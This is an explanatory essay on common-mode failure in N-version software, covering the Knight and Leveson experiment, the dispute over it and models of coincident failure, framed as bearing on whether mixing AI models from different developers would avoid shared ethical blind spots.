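# Common-mode failure in N-version software and what it implies for mixing AI models from different developers

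## What is N-version programming, and why was it expected to work?

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. Several teams independently write programs to the same specification, and a computer then runs them all on the same inputs and takes a vote on their outputs. Engineers hope that the programs will contain different mistakes, so that when one is wrong the others outvote it. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis developed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in the second half of the 1970s, and engineers have since applied the idea in airliners, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection.

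The old engineering question also bears on the ethics of AI. If clients ask a thousand accountants to backdate an invoice, some will do it and others will refuse or ask why. But a single AI model may get the same request in millions of conversations, and its willingness to comply probably varies much less than its wording. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a related point about harmful requests. Because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", so a mistake in one of them affects everyone to whom it applies.

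An obvious remedy is to use models from several developers, whether they vote, check one another or simply serve different people. This would keep any single moral blind spot from turning up everywhere, provided that each developer's model has different ones. Whether they do is an empirical question. Software engineers spent years studying whether different versions of a program fail in the same places, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) extends that work to programs written by AI models. The parallel with ethics is closest where a model breaks a stated norm, or one that nearly everybody shares (an ethical failure, for short), because the output can then be called wrong, as a program's can. The parallel is much looser for contested moral questions, which have no agreed answer to check against.

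### Why a spare copy is not enough

Designers have long used redundancy to protect against hardware failures. They install three identical computing channels, feed them the same data and add a voter that passes on any output that at least two channels agree on. If a component burns out in one channel, the other two carry on. This works because physical breakdowns are mostly independent, so a failure in one channel does little to raise the chance of the same failure in another at the same time.

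Software does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that its failures always come from design flaws, which include everything from a misconceived specification to a slip in the code. A program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the flaw, although engineers may struggle to reproduce the failure because it can depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the machine are doing. Copying software "will also copy the dormant software faults" (Avizienis, 1990, *Software Fault Tolerance*), so three copies of a flawed program will produce the same wrong answer together, and the voter will pass it on as unanimous.

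Redundant hardware parts can also fail together when their design is flawed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The remedy is to make the copies different. Avizienis traces this idea to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner recommended having "separate and independent computers" (then people who did sums) do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Three years later, Babbage proposed preparing two sets of cards to compute a complicated formula in two distinct ways. If the results agreed, he wrote, one could be "quite secure" of their accuracy. That inference holds only if the two ways of calculating are unlikely to go wrong together.

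The UCLA work began in 1975 as "redundant programming" and was called N-version programming by 1977. Chen and Avizienis defined it as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification. "Independent" referred to how the programs were written. The people writing one program were not to interact with those writing another, and wherever practical they were to use different algorithms, programming languages and tools.

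By 1990 Avizienis had turned this into an elaborate procedure. The specification should state completely what the program must do, but not advise how to do it, since such advice steers every team towards the same solution. Gaps and ambiguities are worse, because they can cause related errors even in teams that never meet. A coordinating team answers all questions in writing and keeps the correspondence. If two programs share a flaw, investigators can then look for what he called a "fault leak", such as a casual conversation between teams or a defective compiler that both used. When the finished programs run, supervising software compares their results at agreed points, allowing for harmless differences such as small numerical discrepancies.

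Supervising software can look for a majority among three or more programs, but with two it can only detect a disagreement. That may be enough if the system has a safe state to switch to. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

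### The terms

Suppose several teams each write a small program that returns the number of days in February for a given year. Each program is a *version*.

One team forgets that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The missing rule is a *fault*, a flaw in the program's text or design. It does no harm for most inputs, but given the year 2100, the program returns 29 instead of 28. That is a *failure*, which means a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson defended counting missing output as failure against a critic who counted only wrong answers. They pointed out that, by his definition, you could make any program as reliable as you liked by having it abort on every run.

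Now suppose that a second team stored its answers in a table that ends at 2099, so its version also stops with an error when someone enters 2100. The two versions have a *coincident failure*, meaning that both fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Here the reasons differ. If the second team had instead forgotten the rule about centuries too, the pair would have a *common-mode failure*, a coincident failure with a shared cause. (Knight and Leveson use that term more narrowly, for identical wrong outputs on the same input.) A voter compares only outputs, so the reliability of the whole system depends on whether failures coincide, whatever their causes. The causes matter for predicting whether the next set of versions will do better.

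The last term, *independence*, comes from statistics. A program's behaviour on any given input is fixed, but Littlewood and colleagues explain that nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, so the program has some chance of failing on the next one. Two versions fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it. If version B fails on 1 input in 100 overall, then under independence it also fails on 1 in 100 of the inputs that version A fails on.

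Independence here means that the versions fail independently, which is easy to confuse with the teams working independently. Two teams that have never communicated may still both forget that 2100 is not a leap year.

### What independence would buy

If two versions fail independently, the chance that both fail on the next input is the product of their separate chances. Two versions that each fail on 1 input in 100 would fail together on 1 in 10,000.

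A majority vote among three takes one more step. Let each version fail with probability *p*. All three fail with probability *p*³. A particular pair fails while the third version is right with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. The probability that at least two of the three fail is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 0.01, the formula gives 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about 3 failures in 10,000 inputs, compared with 100 in 10,000 for a single version. It counts every input on which at least two of the three versions fail, including those on which two versions give different wrong answers and the voter finds no majority. The same reasoning applies to five versions, where at least three must fail to defeat the vote.

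| Each version fails on | Majority of three fails on about | Majority of five fails on about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 117 |
| 1 input in 100 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The improvement from voting grows as the versions get better. With three versions, voting reduces failures less than fourfold if each version fails on 1 input in 10, but more than three hundredfold if each fails on 1 in 1,000. Voting gives no gain if the versions fail half the time, and makes things worse if they fail more often. Knight and Leveson summarise the theory as predicting that the failure probability of an N-version system is roughly proportional to the *N*th power of that of a single version. Strictly, that describes a system that fails only when every version does. Under majority voting, the failure probability is roughly proportional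 to the square of a single version's with three versions and the cube with five, which is still enough to make extreme reliability seem easy to achieve.

All of this comes from multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. At the other extreme, if all three versions fail on exactly the same 1 input in 100, the vote also fails on 1 in 100, and the second and third versions add no reliability.

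Even a modest overlap in failures greatly reduces the benefit of voting. Suppose that each version still fails on 1 input in 100, but that a tenth of those failures occur on inputs that defeat all three versions, while the rest are independent. The vote now fails on about 12 inputs in 10,000, compared with 3 if all failures were independent. That makes it eight times more reliable than a single version, rather than thirty-four times. Better programming can make failures rarer, but if the shared proportion stays the same, at least a tenth of each version's failures will still get past the vote, so the gain can never exceed tenfold.

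*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a measure of this overlap called the *dependency factor*, which is the observed rate at which two versions fail together divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. A factor of 1 means independence. In the example just given, any two versions fail together on about 11 inputs in 10,000. Independence predicts 1 in 10,000, so the factor is about 11.

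### The conjecture and the hopes

In their 1977 paper, Chen and Avizienis offered a "fundamental conjecture", not derived from a theory, that the independence of the programming efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. Avizienis later added a second reason to expect the method to work. Even if related faults did get into several versions, differences between the programs might keep the resulting errors from looking alike when the outputs were put to a vote.

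It is a reasonable conjecture, but it claims fairly little. Bishop distinguishes the assumption that teams working separately will make different mistakes, which should make coincident failures less likely, from the much stronger assumption that the versions will fail independently. The figures in the table depend on the second assumption, which could be badly wrong even if the first is true. Avizienis's own wording moved between the two. Knight and Leveson quote one passage from 1985 in which he claims only "a low probability" of similar errors, and another from the same year in which he assumes the errors are "uncorrelated". They considered the first claim untestable because he never said how low the probability was.

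The practical hopes for N-version programming depended on voting being able to turn mediocre programs into an excellent system. In 1984, Avizienis suggested that engineers might cut costs and raise reliability by combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation, the expensive checking that critical software normally receives. In 1990 he still expected faster release and less investment in such checking to offset the expense of writing several versions. Customers could also buy versions from small firms in scattered places. Knight and Leveson report a further suggestion that hobbyist programmers might supply the versions by mail order.

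Other engineers hoped to simplify testing. For much safety-critical software, working out the correct answer to each test is slow and expensive. With two versions, they could skip that step, run both on an enormous number of inputs, and look only at the cases where the outputs differed. But if both versions give the same wrong output, the result looks like a success, so this method can't detect the kind of error that would also defeat a vote.

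Avizienis also thought N-version programming could protect against sabotage. If a malicious programmer hid a harmful function in one version, the other versions would outvote it, and hiding the same function in a majority of separately built versions would be difficult.

Knight and Leveson doubted the assumption that separately written versions would fail independently. They suspected that people working alone on a hard problem still tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the handling of boundary conditions. Several earlier projects had found faults common to more than one version, but none was designed to measure whether failures were independent, and two had assumed they were. N-version systems were already in use on passenger aircraft and in railway signaling when Knight and Leveson published an experiment in 1986 to test the assumption.

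## What did the Knight and Leveson experiment find?

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students write the same program separately, then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. Nearly every version was very reliable by itself. But inputs that caused two or more versions to fail were about ten times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment for years, mostly arguing that Knight and Leveson had not produced the programs properly.

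### How the experiment worked

The students' program was for a hypothetical anti-missile system, a problem that originally came from an aerospace company. It takes up to 100 points detected by radar and a set of parameters. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor.

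Knight and Leveson chose this problem partly because the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in an experiment with three versions. That experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. They wanted to rule out, as far as they could, failures that versions shared only because the specification was ambiguous.

Nine of the students were at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, all graduate students or final-year undergraduates. Knight and Leveson explained the purpose of the experiment and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The students could consult any reference book, because two companies writing versions commercially might also use the same book. They sent their questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, all the students received the answer. They all wrote in Pascal. According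 to their own logs, they spent on average about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it.

Two programs that do the same calculation in a different order can get slightly different numbers, which had caused trouble in the earlier experiment. To keep these differences from looking like failures, Knight and Leveson gave every student a function that compared numbers to a limited precision.

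The students debugged their programs using fifteen sample inputs and the correct outputs. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of cases for each program, because a single set would have tended to remove the shared faults they were looking for.

Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 simple results, such as true-or-false values: a table of 225 entries, a list of 15, and the launch decision. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

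The reference program had already been tested on several million cases at the Research Triangle Institute. It could still have contained a fault, but if it alone had been wrong on some input, all 27 versions would have appeared to fail there together. That never happened, since six versions agreed with it on every input. If all the versions shared a fault with the reference program, the comparison would have missed it, and the true number of coincident failures would be higher than the published number.

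A million inputs is a large sample for this kind of program, because each one represented an unusual event on the radar. Knight and Leveson estimated that if such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of use.

### How often versions failed together

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst version failed 9,656 times but was still right on 99% of inputs. Most versions were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

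Even so, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some coincident failures would occur even under independence, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Let *p*₁ be the first version's failure rate over the million inputs, *p*₂ the second's, and so on up to *p*₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

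*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that only the first version fails is *P*₀ with the factor (1 − *p*₁) replaced by *p*₁. Adding the corresponding probabilities for all 27 versions gives *P*₁, the probability that exactly one version fails. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁.

The published failure counts are enough to calculate these probabilities. The table compares the calculated probabilities with what happened, and separates the inputs on which exactly two versions failed from those on which more than two did.

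| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

If failures were independent, two or more versions would therefore fail together on about 127 inputs. A recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, gives the same figure. The observed 1,255 is 9.9 times as many, so the dependency factor, taken over all 27 versions, is about 10. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs (bottom row), which under independence would probably not have happened even once.

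Chance can't account for a gap of this size. If the expected count is 127, random variation would typically move it by about 11 (the standard deviation, roughly the square root of 127). The observed count is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson calculated 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of 126, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. They approximated the exact probabilities with a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for very rare events, but as Shape of Code points out, the discrepancy is far too large for that to matter.

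The factor of 10 is an average over pairs of versions, and the pairs varied widely. Version 8, written at Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written at Irvine, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Versions 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed much more often but failed together on only 15 inputs, compared with 11 expected under independence. A two-version system built from the second pair would have shown almost no sign of dependence.

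Habits that students at one university might have picked up from the same lecturers did not explain the result. Knight and Leveson checked this, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault involved versions from both universities.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 versions, and about half of them involved two or more versions. Bishop later counted eight distinct mistakes among these. The most widespread was in four versions.

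Many of the unshared faults were ordinary mistakes. In one program, a function call that should have used the coordinates of three points took one coordinate from the wrong point. The program had passed its acceptance test, but this fault caused it to fail on 1,297 of the million inputs.

The shared faults were generally more obscure. Several of the fifteen conditions involve comparing two angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. This is correct in pure mathematics, because two angles in the relevant range are equal exactly when their cosines are. But a computer keeps a limited number of digits, and the supplied comparison function kept even fewer. The cosine hardly changes when an angle is close to zero, so a program that compares cosines can treat different angles as the same. For example, the cosines of 0.05 and 0.1 degrees are both 1.00000 to five decimal places.

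Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. If the points are in a row, the angle is zero when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer handled the zero angle but forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault on a poor understanding of geometry, and they blamed neither on the specification.

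Versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs, however. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions that had it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, because the rest of each program affected when the mistake showed up in the output. But the first version also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

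In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different mistakes that made versions fail on the same inputs. Some of these mistakes were in quite unrelated parts of the programs. The 1,255 inputs therefore include both common-mode failures and coincident failures with no mistake in common.

Such faults could survive testing because a test case exposes a fault only if it lands inside a region of inputs where the program fails, and some of these regions were tiny. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes how he and Paul Ammann mapped these regions for some of the programs. They held all the inputs fixed except two coordinates, varied those two in small steps, and marked where the output was wrong. The failures formed solid patches of very different sizes. One patch showed up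 on a grid with steps of 0.2, but mapping another required steps of 0.000001, on radar coordinates that ran from −40 to 40.

### The dispute

The best-known critics were Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson published a reply that quoted the critics' statements and answered each in turn. Its tone is exasperated, and it calls one of Avizienis's remarks "truly outrageous". He had written that the word "experiment" was misleading because it implied a procedure that others could repeat. They answered that they had published both the procedure and the specification, so anybody could repeat it. (Ron and colleagues did so in 2026, with coding agents in place of students.)

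Some of the criticism was about who wrote the programs. According to Avizienis, the numerical results measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Most of the 27 programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, but Avizienis's own experiments at UCLA had used students too. He pointed out that his students had worked in pairs, for pay, during a summer free of classes. Knight and Leveson could not see why any of this would make people less likely to make the same mistakes. They added that faults in the program of an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

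One such case can't show how a group of professionals would have done. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. But versions could fail less often and still not fail independently. Bishop's review provides some evidence on professionals. It describes a project in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Five of the faults in the finished programs were in only one version, and two were in two versions. All seven came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. So experienced programmers can share faults too, but they may share fewer of the kind that Knight and Leveson's students did. The use of students is therefore still a reason not to expect a dependency factor of 10 elsewhere.

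Avizienis and Lyu also complained that the program was too small to leave much room for diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, while the one for UCLA's most recent experiment, on an automatic landing program for an airliner, was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that they had kept theirs short on purpose. It left out all advice on how to write the program, as Avizienis himself recommended, while the UCLA document specified algorithms, variables and data structures. The difference in the programs' size was not very important either, because Knight and Leveson's averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288, when even a medium-sized industrial program had at least 50,000.

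That answers the comparison with UCLA, but both experiments can still be criticized as small. Knight and Leveson had conceded this in the original paper, noting that many faults in large systems arise where components connect and that their results apply only to duplicating small pieces of such a system. They thought this was realistic, because few projects could afford to write a whole large system two or three times and would probably duplicate only its most critical functions. It is also possible that this particular problem encourages coincident failures because its logic often masks errors until certain inputs expose them, though none of the four critics seems to have raised this.

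Joseph thought that 200 acceptance test cases were far too few, and that random test inputs were unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson said that he had misunderstood the purpose of both. The students had tested their own programs, and the acceptance test only checked that the versions were fit for the experiment. The million inputs simulated the software in use, with random values drawn from what people at Boeing considered a realistic distribution. The programs were also better than those from the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen his test cases to be difficult.

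Still, 200 random cases are a weak test. A version that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing, and even the worst of the 27 versions had about one chance in seven. Knight and Leveson doubted that better testing would have removed the shared faults in particular, since a mistake that several programmers make is one that the people who design the tests may make too. They cited an experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They also cited UCLA's own figures against it. The landing-program teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair, and 11 more came to light afterwards, including another identical pair. Two pairs are very little evidence, but they fit the idea that testing removes unshared faults more readily than shared ones.

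Later evidence gave the critics more support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* covers twenty programs written for NASA, which had seven faults common to more than one program. Most of these were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. Bishop compares the 1986 programs with those from a flight-control experiment that Lyu published in 1993. Lyu's programs went through two rounds of much more extensive acceptance testing. Knight and Leveson's programs had around 3 faults per thousand lines of code, while Lyu's had about 0.5 after the first round and 0.05 after the second, and no fault appeared in more than two of his twelve versions. The objection that Knight and Leveson's programs were tested too little therefore holds up best. More testing probably would have reduced the number of coincident failures, perhaps by a lot, but it would not necessarily have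 made the remaining failures independent.

Avizienis's most sweeping charge was that Knight and Leveson had not really studied N-version programming, because they had not followed UCLA's strict rules on isolation and communication. He conjectured that rigorously applying those rules would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programmers had written the versions independently, as his published definitions required. They had controlled communication in the same way as UCLA, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other. It is hard to see how tighter isolation would have helped with the two shared faults described above, since four programmers had the idea of comparing cosines independently.

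The critics believed UCLA's landing-program experiment showed that their method worked, because it had found so few identical faults. But a count of identical faults doesn't show how often versions fail together, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. A NASA group that included Kelly did test for it, on the twenty programs, which the teams had developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected independence. UCLA's stricter procedures may well reduce shared faults, especially those from the specification, and Bishop credits them with this. But the objection doesn't show that the 1986 result was an artefact of bad method. Brilliant and colleagues also concluded from the faults that minor changes to how the programmers worked would not have made much difference.

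The remaining objection was about what counts as a failure of the whole system. Joseph counted only wrong answers as failures, not votes that ended without a majority. Knight and Leveson were right to reject this definition for an aircraft that needs continuous control, but it is reasonable for systems that can stop safely, like the railway signals that turn red. The objection doesn't affect the main finding, which is about how often individual versions fail on the same input and doesn't involve voting.

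A related complaint does apply to their simulated voting, which treated all 241 results as a single block. Two versions would both count as wrong even if their errors were in different places, while a voter that took each result separately might still have found a correct majority for every one. Knight and Leveson reran the votes with each result taken separately and got identical outcomes.

### What Knight and Leveson concluded

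Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions of this particular program did not fail independently, so a reliability calculation that assumes independence may be much too optimistic. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs and said that other experiments would be needed to find out. Their critics sometimes suggested that they had claimed more than this.

Knight and Leveson wrote that an N-version system might still reach the reliability it needed if engineers used more versions and predicted the benefit with a model that allowed for coincident failures. Their 1985 technical report recommended putting off the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence. The journal paper, as they later quoted it, narrowed that advice to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independence.

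By the time of their reply, Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming would not be their first choice for making software safer. They objected mainly to relying on it for extreme reliability. The American aviation regulator in practice allowed critical airliner systems no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee anything like that. Most experiments, including their own, also hadn't compared it with spending the same money on better testing or on mathematical proof that a program is correct.

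The experiment also left Knight and Leveson unsure why so many of the faults were shared. One possibility, in line with their original suspicion, was that some parts of a problem are harder than others. The questionnaires offered some support for this, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest. Another possibility was that programmers also make plenty of individual mistakes, but compilers and testing catch most of those and leave the common misconceptions behind.

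## Why do programs written separately fail on the same inputs?

Programs written separately tend to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. This can happen even if the programmers never communicate and make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

### How difficulty makes failures coincide

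The proof treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that anyone might write to a given specification, some more likely to be drawn than others. Two teams working separately make two independent draws. Most real projects don't isolate their teams this completely.

The *difficulty function*, θ(*x*), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on the input *x*. For the program that returns the number of days in February, θ(2023) is presumably close to zero. But if three programmers in ten would forget the rule about century years, θ(2100) is at least 0.3. The function depends on the programmers and their methods as well as the problem, so a group who had all just read about the Gregorian calendar would have a different function.

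Write E[θ] for the average of θ over the inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. This is the probability that one randomly drawn version fails on the next input. Now draw two versions. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from one input to another. By definition, it is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

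E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. So if difficulty varies at all, two versions will on average fail together more often than independence would imply, even though the teams shared only the specification.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that θ = 0.001 for all the others. Then

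E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025.

A single version fails on about 0.6% of inputs, and a pair fails together on 0.25%. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on only about 0.0036% of inputs (0.00599²). The dependency factor, which is the ratio of the observed rate to the rate expected under independence, is therefore about 70.

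When one version fails, that is evidence that the input is hard. Before either version runs, the chance that the next input is hard is 1%. If the first version fails on it, that chance rises to 83%, because most failures happen on hard inputs. The second version's chance of failing therefore rises from 0.6% to 42%. If you already knew which input had arrived, the first version's failure would not change the second's chance of failing.

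Eckhardt and Lee compared separately written programs failing on the same inputs to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

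They also warned against assuming that rare failures must be independent. Dividing the formula by (E[θ])² gives

dependency factor = 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])²,

which depends on how much difficulty varies relative to its average. Suppose that programs can fail only on a fraction *h* of inputs, all equally hard. The factor is then simply 1/*h*, however hard those inputs are, so it grows as the hard inputs become rarer.

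Testing can therefore make programs more reliable and less independent at the same time. If testing removed every failure outside the hard 1% of inputs in the example, a single version would fail on 0.5% of inputs instead of 0.6%. Pairs would still fail together on 0.25%, so the dependency factor would rise from 70 to 100.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some inputs were much harder than others. Eight of the 27 versions failed on each of the two worst inputs, which suggests a θ of about 0.3 for those inputs, compared with an average of 0.0007 over all inputs.

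Eckhardt and Lee's result is about the average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might have produced, so a particular pair may never fail together. Engineers also can't use the formula to predict the dependency factor for a new project because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating θ for even one input would take a large number of separately written programs. The model explains why nobody should assume independence, but the overlap between actual programs still has to be measured.

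### Forcing the programs to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw from the same collection of programs with the same odds. Managers can make the odds differ by requiring the teams to use, for example, different programming languages or testing methods. This is called *forced diversity*, and it goes further than keeping the teams apart. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to cover forced diversity.

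Let θ_A be the difficulty function for programs written by method A, and θ_B the one for method B. On a given input, a version of each kind both fail with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging over the inputs gives

E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions could in theory fail together less often than independence predicts.

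Suppose that a different 1% of inputs is hard for each method, and that the difficulties are still 0.5 for hard inputs and 0.001 for the rest. Each version still fails on 0.6% of inputs. Two versions that use different methods both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.001 on the 2% of inputs that are hard for one method or the other, and with probability 0.001² on the remaining 98%. The overall probability that both fail is 0.000011, about 0.3 times the independent rate.

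The table shows how quickly that advantage disappears if the hard inputs overlap.

| How the two versions are written | Both fail on about | Dependency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 1 input in 400 | 70 |
| Two methods, a tenth of each one's hard inputs in common | 1 in 3,800 | 7 |
| Two methods, a hundredth in common | 1 in 28,000 | 1 |
| Two methods, none in common | 1 in 91,000 | 0.3 |

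To reach even independence, the methods must share no more hard inputs than they would by chance, which here means that 99% of the inputs that are hard for one method must be easy for the other. Forced diversity can be useful even if it falls far short of that. If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, failures are seven times as frequent as under independence, but a tenth as frequent as with a single method.

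Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_Aθ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The expected joint failure rate of a mixed pair is therefore no higher than the mean of the rates for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If A and B are equally good, mixing them can reduce joint failures and won't increase them, on average. If B produces much worse programs, two versions written by method A may be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case in which two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses do better together than the two best methods.

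All this applies to a system that fails only if both versions fail. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for majority voting among three versions, where mixing methods can make the system less reliable. For example, there might be three groups of hard inputs and three methods, each of which always fails on a different pair of groups. If one version were written by each method, each group would cause two of the three versions to fail, so the majority vote would be wrong on all three groups. A vote among three versions written by the same method would be wrong on only two.

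### How far engineers can choose the differences

Littlewood and colleagues explain why project managers can seldom make the ideal choice, which is one method that is good at one class of inputs and another that is good at the rest. Engineers rarely know methods' strengths and weaknesses in that much detail. If they know anything, it is usually which mistakes a method tends to prevent, and the effect of those mistakes also depends on how often the affected inputs occur.

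There is very little evidence that anyone can deliberately produce a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for the interceptor programs and negative for the other set, which came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". The calculation required 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, far more than a real project would ever have.

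Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, reanalyzed the interceptor data by pairing versions from Virginia with versions from Irvine. The average pair failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts. The overall factor of 10 is lower because it counts an input once, however many versions fail on it. Knight and Leveson had not told the two groups to use different methods, so this is a poor test of forced diversity, but it fits Knight and Leveson's finding that versions from different universities shared faults.

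Using different programming languages is an obvious thing to try, and there is much more data on it. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) reports a small benefit from mixing languages across 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, which have a lot in common. Less similar languages might help more, although Bishop reviewed experiments that included both low-level assembler and highly structured languages, and found that the choice of language had little to do with how many design or specification faults the versions shared. That makes sense if the mistakes come from misunderstanding the problem, such as its geometry, because that can happen in any language.

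Popov and colleagues still recommend forcing diversity. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will make failures nearly independent in a particular project, but their analysis found that it performs well in the worst case when managers are unsure how reliable each method will be. This supports using different methods when the cost is acceptable, but it doesn't justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which would assume that they fail independently.

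### Gaps in the specification

The difficulty function doesn't explain why an input is difficult. One cause is the specification, the one thing all the teams are meant to share. If it omits a case, every programmer has to guess, and they may make the same guess.

An early example comes from the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, Germany (KFK), where three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program in three languages from one specification. According to Bishop, the researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of these 12, perhaps because the people who designed the tests relied on the same incomplete text. Of the 18 faults left, 10 came from the specification. In ten cases, two of the three versions had a fault in common.

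In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), a reactor protection experiment with English, Norwegian and Finnish teams, all the remaining faults came from the specification. Most of them were nevertheless in only one version, because the programmers had interpreted the gaps in the specification differently. When researchers later ran new versions against the original "perfect" PODS programs, they found one more fault that the originals shared, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

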